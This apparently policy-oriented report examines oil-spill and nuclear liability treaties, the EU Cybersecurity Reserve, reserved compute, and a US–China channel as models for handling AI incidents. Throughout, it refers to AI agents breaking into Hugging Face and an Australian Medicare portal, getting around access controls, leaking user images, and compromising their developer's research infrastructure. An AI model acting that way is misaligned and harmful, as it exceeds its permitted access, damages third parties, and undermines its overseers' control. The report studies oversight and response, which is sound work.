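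Two treaties, the 1992 Civil Liability Convention and the 1992 Fund Convention, contain most of the rules. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), two intergovernmental organisations in London, manage the oil companies' contributions. According to the IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), 145 states are party to the first treaty and 122 to the second.

### The shipowner and its insurer

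The Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's registered owner strictly liable for oil pollution, so victims do not have to prove fault. The owner avoids liability only if it proves that war or an exceptional natural disaster caused the damage, or that the damage was entirely due to sabotage or to a public authority's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids.

In return, the treaty limits what the owner has to pay. The limit is in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about $1.33 each in March 2025. It is SDR 4.51 million for ships of up to 5,000 units of gross tonnage, plus SDR 631 for each additional unit, up to a maximum of SDR 89.77 million. A tanker of 50,000 units therefore has a limit of about SDR 32.9 million, or $44 million. An owner loses this protection if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing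 that damage would probably result.

Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have insurance or other financial security, such as a bank guarantee, up to its liability limit. A government certifies the cover, and the ship carries the certificate. The treaty text, in IOPC Funds' *Liability and compensation for oil pollution damage* (2018), requires each member state to ensure that every such ship using its ports is covered, "wherever registered", so a port state can demand a certificate even if the ship's flag state never joined the treaty. The insurer cannot end the cover early without giving the authorities three months' notice.

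Victims can claim directly from the insurer. It cannot refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner is bankrupt, but it can refuse if the owner deliberately caused the damage. Victims sue in the state where the pollution occurred, and the other member states must recognise the judgment.

### The oil companies' share

The 1992 Fund pays when the damage exceeds the owner's limit, when the owner has a valid defence (except war), or when neither the owner nor an insurer can pay. It brings the total available for one spill to SDR 203 million. Companies in the Fund's member states finance it if they receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. Those states report the companies' names and the amounts of oil they receive, so the Fund can bill the companies without help from the shipowner's government.

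States can also join a Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to SDR 750 million. It had 33 members in early 2026, and Solomon Islands was due to become the 34th in November. The fund has not yet had to pay for a spill.

The Fund raises most of its money after a spill. Its general reserve covers up to SDR 4 million per incident, and the member states raise the rest through a special levy. In June 2024 a dredger hit the tanker Marine Honour in Singapore. Five months later the members approved a levy of £40 million, of which £30 million was due in March 2025. That came to about two pence per tonne of oil. In this report's terms, the insurance certificate is close to pre-positioning, while the levy is a pre-commitment to raise the money later.

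### One spill through the layers

In December 2007 a drifting crane barge struck the Hebei Spirit, a Chinese-flagged tanker anchored off the west coast of South Korea. About 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped. According to IOPC Funds (2019), people and businesses filed 127,483 claims, and the courts eventually awarded 432.9 billion Korean won (KRW), or £295 million.

| Layer | Total available, including lower layers | Paid for the Hebei Spirit, before interest |
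|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's insurer | Up to SDR 89.77 million ($119 million) | KRW 139.4 billion |
| 1992 Fund | SDR 203 million ($270 million) | KRW 182.2 billion |
| Supplementary Fund | SDR 750 million ($997 million) | Nothing |
| South Korean government | No treaty limit | KRW 111.3 billion |

The first two layers covered only 74 per cent of the awards. When claims exceed the total available, the Fund reduces every payment by the same proportion, so each claimant would have lost about a quarter of their award. South Korea instead passed a special law under which the government paid claimants in full and took over their claims against the insurer and the Fund. The Supplementary Fund covers only spills that happen after a state joins. The Supplementary Fund's limit would have been almost KRW 1,190 billion at the exchange rate used for the 1992 Fund, more than enough to pay every award.

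Samsung Heavy Industries, which operated the barge, limited its own liability to KRW 5.6 billion under separate rules. The oil treaties had directed victims to the party that was certain to have insurance, whether or not it had caused the accident. The insurer and the Fund then tried to recover their money from Samsung.

The court proceedings ended in September 2019, almost 12 years after the spill. South Korean fishermen did not have to wait that long because their government could afford to pay them first.

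### Clean-up costs and slow payments

The treaties cover the cost of responding to a spill as well as the damage it causes. Under the IOPC Funds' *Claims Manual* (2019), responders can recover the cost of reasonable measures to prevent or reduce pollution, wherever they take them. This applies even if no oil escapes, provided that there was a "grave and imminent threat" of pollution. An authority can therefore send out ships early and still claim the cost if the tanker spills no oil.

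Responders and victims compete for the same limited sum. After the Hebei Spirit spill, South Korea's central and local governments agreed to "stand last in the queue" for their clean-up and other costs, as Interspill's *Current IOPC Fund Issues* explains. IOPC Funds (2016) put the governments' postponed claims at KRW 611.7 billion, more than the courts later awarded to all other claimants. A poorer government might have had to claim alongside its own fishermen, leaving less money for them.

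Reimbursement takes months even when the insurer cooperates. The Marine Honour's insurer claimed more than $21 million and 7.7 million Singapore dollars from the Fund for clean-up and related costs. The Fund agreed to an $11 million provisional payment nine months after the spill, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). By the end of 2025, the Fund had approved 268 of 592 claims. Oil had also reached Malaysia, where 137 fishers claimed for losses. Experts did not visit them to assess those claims until December 2025, a year and a half after the spill. The Fund can make a provisional assessment for claimants at risk of financial hardship, but only after someone has filed and documented a claim.

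The Fund is most useful when nobody else will pay. The barge Gulfstream had no insurer when it sank off Tobago in February 2024, and investigators have not established who owned it. The tug connected with it was arrested in Angola but escaped. The Fund had nevertheless assessed 236 of 357 claims by the end of 2025, including claims for clean-up in Tobago and the Dutch island of Bonaire.

### BP's 20 billion dollars

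After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, BP agreed with the US government to set aside $20 billion for victims, about 20 times the maximum available under the oil treaties for a tanker spill. An editorial in The Korea Times (2013) compared this with the Hebei Spirit spill, noting that American victims had immediately received emergency payments of $3,200, equal to six months' lost income. The editorial was criticising Samsung for refusing to pay more, but by its account the American victims were also paid much faster.

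BP is a British company, so the United States was negotiating as a host state, and it could expect cooperation because BP was rich and had a large American business to protect. Trinidad and Tobago could not negotiate with the Gulfstream's owner. An agreement after a spill can produce more money than any treaty, but only for a government with leverage over a company that can afford to pay. A small state can rely on the tanker rules, although they provide less money.

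### One country's courts for nuclear accidents

The nuclear liability treaties also use strict liability and compulsory insurance but, unlike the oil-spill treaties, send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines them as possible models for AI harm. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, victims claim from the operator of the nuclear plant. The Paris Convention requires at least €700 million of private insurance, another €500 million of national cover and €300 million backed jointly by its members.

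A victim in a neighbouring country does not have to prove fault and has a single defendant, who cannot blame a supplier. One court can also share a limited sum fairly between victims in different countries. But the victim has to claim abroad, perhaps in another language, before judges in a country that may want to protect its own nuclear industry. The victim also cannot sue a negligent supplier. Germany and Austria objected to this during the Paris Convention negotiations because it lets a party at fault avoid responsibility.

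Whether victims can claim may also depend on which treaties their country has joined. Until the late 1980s, the Paris and Vienna nuclear liability systems operated separately, so an accident in a country belonging to one did not automatically give victims in the other a claim.

Applying the nuclear rule to AI would first require deciding where the incident happened. If a model controlled from California runs on servers in Ireland and damages a hospital in Kenya, the incident could arguably be placed in any of the three countries. Choosing California would make it easier to obtain logs and enforce a judgment against the developer. Under the oil treaties' rule, the case would go to Kenya, where the damage occurred. That would be easier for the hospital, but a Kenyan judgment is worth little unless the court can reach an insurer or deposit, so the oil rule depends on having the money in place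 beforehand.

### Proposals for AI

Tran suggests that an effective system would probably combine strict liability, pooled compensation and international risk-sharing. She also considers how the layers of nuclear insurance might apply to AI, but does not propose a specific scheme. Others have proposed particular parts of such a system. Tran cites a November 2025 Financial Times article in which Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called for governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance. Mengesha's proposed bond, mentioned at the start of this report, would penalise developers that ignore their own warning signs.

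| Arrangement | Proposed or offered by | Who would pay | What would trigger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary insurance | Insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London | Company buying the policy | A loss the policy covers |
| Compulsory insurance | Bengio | Developers, through premiums | On the nuclear model, damage without proof of fault |
| Bond | Mengesha | Developer | Failure to act on its own declared danger signs |
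| Layered insurance and funds | Tran, as a model to consider | Insurers, then national funds, then states jointly | Damage exceeding the layer below |
| International no-fault fund | Tran, as a model to consider | Undecided | Proof of harm, without proof of fault |

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to have any of these. Companies can buy insurance voluntarily, but a victim abroad may not know that a policy exists and may have no right to claim from the insurer.

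A bond gives a developer a reason to act early, because the developer could lose the money before anyone is hurt. But if the developer responds properly to every warning and its model still disables a hospital, the developer keeps the bond, so none of it goes to the hospital. Insurance could pay the hospital, but it may give the developer less reason to be careful unless premiums rise with risk.

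The closest precedent for an international no-fault fund is the scheme that compensated people injured by COVID-19 vaccines supplied through Covax, the global distribution programme. It reached people in countries with weak courts and insurance markets. Tran notes that copying it with public money is open to objection because governments wanted rapid vaccination for everyone's benefit, whereas AI developers mainly pursue private profit. If states covered AI losses, taxpayers would pay for harm caused by companies whose shareholders kept the gains.

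An industry levy would largely avoid that objection. If it followed the oil treaties, it could be paid by developers or by large companies in each member state that buy AI services, which correspond to the companies receiving oil. Customers are easier for a host state to bill, but charging them would do little to make developers careful. It would also make hospitals and banks pay for accidents in which they may be the victims. It might be better to deduct the levy from customers' payments to the developer, so that the developer bears the cost, although it could raise its prices to compensate.

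### How far the comparison holds

An AI developer has no tonnage from which to calculate an insurance limit. The losses it could cause also have no obvious ceiling, because one model can damage many organisations at once, whereas a tanker can spill only the oil on board. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic incident is $1 billion of property damage, almost exactly the most that the oil system can pay for any spill. However, an insurance limit does not have to match the worst possible loss. After the Hebei Spirit spill, insurance paid about a third of the compensation awarded, and the 1992 Fund raised the share paid to almost three-quarters. For AI, legislators would have to choose another basis for the limit, such as the developer's revenue or number of users, and decide who pays above it.

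Insurers might also refuse to cover the most dangerous risks. Tran argues that private insurance works best when losses are foreseeable and bounded, and many AI harms are neither. The law could restrict exclusions, as the oil treaties do, but insurers might then stop selling policies. Shipowners partly solve this through mutual insurance, where members cover one another. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports that 7,814 ships were in one voluntary scheme that repays the Fund for spills from small tankers. A mutual insurer for frontier developers could spread its losses far less, because there are only a few such developers and the same flaw could affect several of them at once. The wealthiest developers could instead provide a deposit or bank guarantee, which the oil treaty also accepts.

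A host state can require a certificate before a developer sells to local customers, even though AI services arrive over the internet rather than through a physical checkpoint such as a port. If the developer has no certificate, the state can block its services or stop businesses paying for them. Tanker insurance pays for pollution wherever the ship was going, and a developer's security could likewise cover harm unrelated to its local sales, such as an internal agent breaking into a computer in a country where the company sells a different product. On those terms, the security required for OpenAI's ordinary business in Australia could have covered the cost of the Medicare breach.

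A small country may worry that a developer would leave rather than provide financial security for its market alone. The oil treaty reduces this problem because every member accepts the same certificate. The treaty also works without the participation of the country that controls the ship. The United States is only an observer at the IOPC Funds, and the Fund Convention applies to China only in Hong Kong, yet the Fund paid for a Chinese-flagged tanker's spill in South Korea. Host states could therefore begin a similar AI scheme without the United States or China if they hold enough of the money themselves or use insurers within their legal reach.

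The certificate would not help victims of a thief running stolen weights or of an anonymous user of a public model. In these cases, as in the Gulfstream spill, only a common fund could pay. But the oil Fund requires claimants to prove that the pollution came from a tanker, and victims of an AI incident may be unable to prove that a model caused the damage without logs that the developer or attacker controls. An AI fund would need its own investigators and might have to accept weaker evidence.

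Choosing whom to hold liable is also harder for AI than for oil spills. A developer that runs its own agent resembles a ship's owner and can reasonably bear the claim. But if a small company modifies a public model and sells it to a clinic, the company may be unable to pay, and the original developer may not know the product exists. Tran considers it almost impracticable to allocate liability across such supply chains. A first treaty could avoid much of this problem by covering only models that the developer still controls.

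The oil Fund compensates only measurable economic loss. Under that rule, many people whom Grok digitally undressed would receive nothing for their humiliation, so an AI fund would need fixed payments or another way to value such harm.

International agreement could take a long time. States revised a similar treaty for chemicals and other hazardous cargoes in 2010, but expect it to take effect only in 2027. Daily FT's *HNS Convention nears 2027 entry with $360 m compensation cap* gives the treaty's compensation limit as SDR 250 million per incident. National laws requiring financial security could start sooner, and governments could agree on a common certificate later.

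### Cash for the first week

A team trying to remove an AI agent from a hospital network needs money immediately. Compensation can wait for a court or an assessor, though victims suffer from the delay. Under the oil system, responders mostly pay their own costs and claim them back later, which works for South Korea but could stop a small agency from hiring help at all.

Fifty outside specialists at $3,000 a day would cost about $1 million for the first week of a response, while compensation for damaged businesses could run to hundreds of millions. A government could therefore hold a small response fund and let a named official spend it immediately, without first proving who caused the incident. The law could then make the developer or its insurer refill the fund by repaying reasonable costs, including the cost of disconnecting a seriously threatened system that the agent never reached.

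A state that cannot afford even this could require the developer to deposit part of its security locally in cash. Depositing $10 million in each of 30 countries would tie up $300 million, and most of it would probably be outside the countries that needed it, as can happen when bank regulators ring-fence a bank's assets within their own borders. A shared fund that any member could draw on would need less cash, but its members would have to agree beforehand that one official's request is enough to release the money.

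Either fund would need good records to recover what it spends. The oil Fund requires documents showing each expense, and Australian officials could not say how much staff time the Medicare breach had taken. Responders should log their hours and purchases from the first day, even before they know which company will receive the bill.

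## The EU Cybersecurity Reserve and the case for reserved compute

A government with cash on the first day of an incident still has to find available specialists, check that it can trust them and agree on a contract. The EU has done most of this in advance for cyberattacks. Its Cybersecurity Reserve is a group of private companies that have already agreed to help in a serious incident. The *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), in force since February of that year, provides the legal basis. A similar reserve for AI incidents would need different specialists, and they could do little without access to the developer's model and logs.

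### How the Reserve works

The European Commission has overall responsibility for the Reserve, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it. Under an agreement of August 2025, ENISA hires the companies and decides on requests from member states. Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, counts 47 companies. Each must have experience of similar work, secure systems, no conflicts of interest and, where a member state requires it, staff with security clearance. ENISA also checks who controls each company. The Act allows a European firm under foreign control to take part only if the necessary expertise might otherwise be unavailable and the security risk is proportionate to the benefit.

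A hospital needs its national cyber crisis authority or incident response team to apply to the Reserve for it, through the country's single contact point. The application describes the victim, the possible impact, the help needed and what the country has already done, because the Reserve only supplements national efforts. ENISA must decide within 48 hours, but the Act requires only that the companies be able to start "within a short timeframe". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days, so a country that applied on the first day of such an attack might not get an answer until the last.

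When several countries apply at once, ENISA compares the severity of the incidents, their potential impact and the risk that they will spread across borders. It also considers how important the victims are and how much each applicant has done to help itself. If two requests rank equally, a member state goes ahead of an EU institution or an outside country. The Act does not weight the criteria, so officials would still have to decide whether a contained attack on one large hospital matters more than a spreading attack on several small water companies.

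The EU can pay for some of the specialists' time in advance. If nobody needs them during the agreed period, the companies provide exercises, training or security tests instead. This makes the spending easier to defend in a budget debate, because it buys something useful even in a year without incidents. But days used for training in October can't be used for an attack in December, so a contract should hold some days back until the end of the period.

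### What 36 million euros buys

The European Commission is contributing €36 million over three years, or €12 million a year. At an illustrative rate of €3,000 per specialist per day, that would pay for 4,000 days of work a year, or 50 specialists for 80 days. That could cover a few serious incidents a year, but not one that hit all 27 member states at once. Unspent money carries over automatically to the following year, so officials have less reason to spend it unnecessarily at year's end.

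Most of the support so far seems to have gone into prevention. DCOD's *Rapport annuel consolidé 2025 de l'ENISA* (2026) reports that ENISA provided 145 support services in 2025, including 75 penetration tests (attempts to break into a client's systems to find weaknesses), 23 exercises and only 16 incident-response retainers. The total may include services from an earlier ENISA support scheme, since the agency took over the Reserve only in August. It is not publicly clear whether the Reserve has yet sent anyone to a large-scale incident, so its speed in an emergency is unproven.

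### Access for countries outside the EU

A country outside the EU can use the Reserve if it belongs to the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme, on terms that include the Reserve. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must also authorise support for that country. The Record reports that Moldova was the first to gain access. Ukraine followed in June 2026. Ukraine had to amend its agreement with the programme, and UNN's *Ukraine has gained official access to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* reports that the Ukrainian parliament ratified the change. The Commission proposed authorising support for Ukraine on 18 May, and the Council had approved it by 15 June, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

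Four weeks is fast for the Council but too slow during an attack, so a country has to complete these steps beforehand. Even then its position is weaker than a member state's. The Commission must answer its requests "without undue delay", rather than within 48 hours as it must for member states. Each authorisation lasts at most a year, and the Council can withdraw it early if relations deteriorate, which could happen during the crisis in which the country needs help.

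### The crisis plan around it

The Reserve is one part of the EU's plan for cyber crises, which the Council adopted as a non-binding recommendation in June 2025. Under the plan, national incident response teams share technical findings through a technical network, and senior crisis officials coordinate through EU-CyCLONe (the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network). Ministers handle the most serious cases through the EU's general arrangements for political crises. A member state that applies to the Reserve must inform the technical network and, where appropriate, EU-CyCLONe, so other countries get an early warning.

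In an AI incident, someone should also tell the Commission's AI Office. The Act sets out no procedure for this. ENISA reports its decisions to the Commission, but a decision can take two days. The Commission could tell ENISA to forward any application that mentions an AI agent as soon as it arrives. Officials could then ask the developer for logs while responders were still travelling to the victim.

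### Borrowing specialists from other governments

Nuclear emergencies are handled differently because most of the specialists work for governments. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention on assistance through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation. It lets a state ask for help even if the accident happened in another country. The IAEA keeps a register, RANET, of teams and equipment that governments are prepared to lend, such as radiation surveyors and medical specialists. Registration does not oblige a government to send them.

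| | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Nuclear assistance convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Private companies | Mostly national teams on a register |
| Obligation to help | Contract, once ENISA approves the request | None; each state decides |
| Who directs them | Depends on the agreement with the company | The state that asked, within its territory |
| Who pays | EU | The helper, or the state that asked |
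| Claims for damage | Liability terms in each agreement | The state that asked takes on most claims |

Under the convention, the state that asks for help normally protects foreign responders from arrest and lawsuits over their work, though it can opt out of parts of this protection when it joins the convention. In the EU scheme, the Commission, ENISA and the national authorities have no contractual liability for damage that responders cause to third parties, and each company has to negotiate its own position.

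Immunity would matter in an AI incident too. A British tester helping Australia might have to copy private files from a compromised server or disconnect a system that patients rely on. Few people would volunteer if they could face prosecution or a lawsuit in a foreign court. A state could grant named teams immunity in advance and exclude deliberate misconduct, as the nuclear convention does.

### Staff for an AI reserve

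The Reserve could already help a hospital whose network an AI agent had damaged, because its rules do not depend on whether a person or a model carried out the attack. Its specialists could remove the agent's programs and restore the hospital's systems. But they might not know how to examine the model, reproduce its behaviour or judge whether a repair would last. The Reserve would not cover harm without a break-in, such as Grok's sexualised images.

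An AI reserve could therefore combine the two approaches. Private security companies would work for the victims under contract. Government institutes such as Britain's AISI would register people who can examine models, because few security companies employ them. These institutes are small, so the register should show how many people each could spare at once. Otherwise, two countries might count on the same engineers.

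The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what a few outsiders can do. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. It gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and unusually generous use of its models to analyse them. The three researchers took no payment and concentrated on about a week of activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

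OpenAI granted this access voluntarily, after the attack was over. A government team would need a right to the same access from the first day. It would also need to be free to share its findings with other affected governments, though it might have to keep unpatched security flaws secret from the public.

### Renting chips all year or on call

The cost of an investigation depends heavily on how much investigators have to search. Antipov (2026) reports in *50 петабайт улик* that OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes), uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. If chips account for all of that cost, it comes to about $3 per chip per hour.

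A smaller public reserve might hold 1,000 chips. At $3 an hour each, renting them continuously would cost $26.3 million a year. A government could instead pay a cloud company to guarantee the chips when needed. Suppose the company charged 10 per cent of the full annual price for this guarantee, plus double the hourly rate during an incident. Suppose also that responders used the chips for 30 days a year.

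| Arrangement for 1,000 chips | Fixed cost per year | Extra cost or income | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous rental, idle between incidents | $26.3 million | None | $26.3 million |
| Continuous rental, lent to researchers for 335 days at $2 an hour | $26.3 million | $16.1 million income | $10.2 million |
| On-call contract | $2.6 million | $4.3 million for 30 days of use | $6.9 million |

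On these assumptions, an on-call contract is cheaper than an idle block unless responders need the chips for more than about 164 days a year. Lending the block to researchers narrows the gap. The Cybersecurity Reserve similarly converts unused specialist time into training, but researchers can return chips at once, unlike days already spent on training.

An on-call contract is cheaper but less reliable. The cloud company has to take the chips away from another customer at short notice, and it may have promised the same chips to several governments, which would probably all call at once in a widespread AI incident. A government could continuously rent a small block, enough to run an isolated copy of a model and begin an investigation, and have an on-call contract for the rest. It should test that contract without warning at least once a year.

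Neither arrangement would pay for a search on OpenAI's scale for long. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* converts the daily cost to €444,000. At that rate, the Cybersecurity Reserve's three-year budget would last 81 days. Its annual budget, divided equally among the member states, would give each about as much as OpenAI spends on the search in a day.

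### Moving 50 petabytes

Suppose a government had enough chips and ordered OpenAI to send it the data. Transferring 50 petabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, which is very fast even for a data centre, would take about 46 days if the connection never slowed down or failed.

A connection ten times faster would reduce this to less than five days. The company could also send the data by plane on about 2,500 disks of 20 terabytes each, though someone would have to copy, check and reload them all. Once the data arrived, a public reserve with 1,000 chips would take about seven times as long to search it as OpenAI does with 7,000, if both used the same methods.

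Most investigations need only a small part of such an archive. Sending 1 per cent of it over the slower connection would take about 11 hours. The difficulty is finding the right 1 per cent, which requires searching the data where it is stored. In the first stages, OpenAI uses models to look for cases where agents changed websites, got around access controls or used passwords and other sensitive data. Staff then examine each suspicious case, which takes between 45 minutes and several days. A team of ten with 200 cases averaging two days each would need 40 working days, however many chips it had.

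Victims wait while a developer works out what its agents did. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI's agents gained access in June to non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website, and that the late notice was attributed to the volume of data. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI was still trying to establish the full extent of its agents' activity as of 25 September, two months after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. A government investigating a particular break-in could start with the victim's address and the dates, and search much faster than a company looking for every possible victim.

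### A right to work inside the developer's systems

In incidents like these, a right to search the logs inside the developer's systems could therefore be more useful to investigators than a public data centre. The developer already has the data, the chips and the software for reading its logs, and its engineers can explain unfamiliar records. Investigators can start with a narrow search and take away copies of only the evidence they need. They can also study an internal model without making another copy of its weights.

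Leaving most of the logs in place also protects users' privacy. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, so records of agents' activity may well contain private material. A government that copied the whole archive would have to secure it and might break privacy laws in the countries where the users live.

For investigators to use their right of access on the first day of an incident, the developer would have to prepare in advance. It would create accounts for named investigators, let them practise on old logs, guarantee them a share of its chips during an incident and assign an engineer to help them at any hour. The Commission can already demand access to evaluate a model, but it has to make a new request each time.

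A developer could reasonably object that every outsider with an account is a security risk. If 20 host states each sent five people, it would have to admit 100 strangers during an emergency. The states could instead choose a joint team of perhaps ten that would report to all of them. Each government would have to trust people it had not appointed, but most small states could not supply a qualified team anyway.

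The developer may also show investigators only what it wants them to see. It controls the accounts, and it may have deleted or changed records before the team arrives. One safeguard would be to require the developer to regularly send an outside body a digital fingerprint of its logs, a short code calculated from their contents. The fingerprint reveals nothing about users, and it will no longer match the logs if someone alters them later. It cannot show whether the developer recorded everything.

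The home state could still keep foreign investigators out. Under the American order of June 2026, even a British engineer in Anthropic's office would have lost access to the two models. The joint team would therefore need an American licence in advance. Including American officials in the team might make the American government more willing to grant one.

Some incidents require hardware outside the developer's control. OpenAI says its models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure in July. Investigators could not safely rely on a system that the model under investigation might still be able to alter. They would need to copy the evidence to a clean machine and perhaps run the model there offline. Public chips would also be essential if the developer refused to cooperate, or if attackers were using a model with public weights. Responders could download such a model and begin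 testing it within hours.

### Who owns the spare computers

If a government rents chips for this purpose, their owner may have a stake in the investigation. For example, if a government used Amazon's chips to investigate Anthropic, Amazon would be helping to produce evidence against a major customer in which it has invested. Even if Amazon behaved impeccably, the findings would be easier to challenge.

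A data centre's location doesn't remove this problem. The Australian company NextDC plans to open a A$7 billion AI campus in Sydney with OpenAI in late 2027. TelecomTV's *OpenAI teams up down under for sovereign AI* reports that the partners describe it as sovereign infrastructure and intend it for government and defence work, among other uses. Australian officials would have enforcement jurisdiction over the building and could order machines there to be disconnected. But if they rented chips there to investigate another break-in by OpenAI's agents, they would rely on a site developed with the company under investigation.

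The specialists can have the same conflict. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike as an outside adviser on the July attack. Such an adviser has useful knowledge of the case but should not then investigate its client for a government. ENISA's ownership check would not necessarily detect this relationship, because it examines which country controls a company. The Act's separate rule on conflicts of interest is more relevant, but whoever runs an AI reserve would also need to know whether each supplier invests in, sells to or works for any frontier developer.

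Few large cloud companies could answer no to all of those questions. A government could contract with two of them and use whichever had weaker ties to the developer involved. It could also reserve time on a public supercomputer, whose operators have less to lose commercially. Scientists using the machine would have to accept that their work might stop without warning, and the operators would need to check beforehand that it could run the developer's model.

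## The US–China incident channel and proposals for shared crisis rules

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, so their governments are usually the only ones that could stop a model at its source. Emergency specialists and reserved compute are little help to a host state that hears about an incident three months late, as Australia did. The channel could let the two leading home states warn each other sooner, but so far it exists only as one sentence in each government's account of the visit.

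### What the two governments have published

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the channel. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due "by November" according to the White House and "in November" according to Beijing.

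According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, superintelligence (SI). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept using its own. In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a system that far surpasses people, so a government that did not want to answer a call could claim that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an SI incident. This is unlikely while the White House uses the term for all AI, but a shared definition would remove the excuse.

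Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave slightly more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. A channel for "serious" incidents might exclude small intrusions such as the Medicare breach, and "alerting" implies that the government with the information makes the first call. However, the speech does not bind either government.

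The two governments left the details for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Before the summit, investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

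When Xi met Trump, he said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* mentions a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

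Bessent presented a different result as one of the trip's main achievements. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks include this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

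### The duty of notice after Chernobyl

The United States and China have already accepted a much more precise duty to warn other countries about nuclear accidents. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and a second convention that lets countries call on one another's specialists for help.

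The duty to notify begins when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state responsible must then "forthwith" notify the countries that are or may be affected, directly or through the UN's nuclear organisation, the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then whatever it knows about the cause, the likely development and the protective measures it has taken.

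| Question | US–China channel | 1986 nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | Undefined | A release, or likely release, that could affect safety in another state |
| Must a state give notice? | No published duty | Yes, "forthwith" |
| Who receives it? | The other government | The IAEA and states that are or may be affected |
| Who answers? | Not announced | A contact point that each state names |
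| At what hours? | Not announced | Continuously |
| Must a state answer questions? | No published duty | Promptly, as far as reasonably practicable |

The convention contains no numerical threshold or deadline, so the state that has the accident decides whether the release matters abroad and how soon "forthwith" means. It sets no penalty for failing to report. It also lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The United States and China would probably want a similar exception for military AI, even though a malfunction in a military system might be the easiest kind of AI incident to mistake for an attack.

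Neighbouring states can detect a hidden nuclear accident with radiation monitors, but no comparable instrument would show Australia that a foreign AI agent had read files in a government portal. A duty to notify other states of AI incidents would therefore depend much more on what the home state's government knows, which depends on what its companies have to report.

The nuclear duty also assumes that the state can tell who may be affected. Wind and rivers give a reasonable guide after a reactor accident, but after an AI agent has spent weeks online, the developer may have to search its logs for months to find every victim. An AI convention could require an early warning to every member, with technical signs that each could look for in its own networks, followed by notice to particular victims.

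### What Washington and Beijing would have to report

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no general federal reporting duty, so if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the White House might first hear about it from the Chinese government.

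Triolo suggests that notice could be required when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. That would cover an intrusion like the one in the Medicare portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital, a threshold the Medicare breach would not meet.

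A threshold could also combine several measures. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for computer failures at financial companies. The measures in those rules include more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states affected and more than €100,000 in losses. Officials can check such numbers during an incident, and the numbers are low enough that a problem would reach them well before it became a catastrophe.

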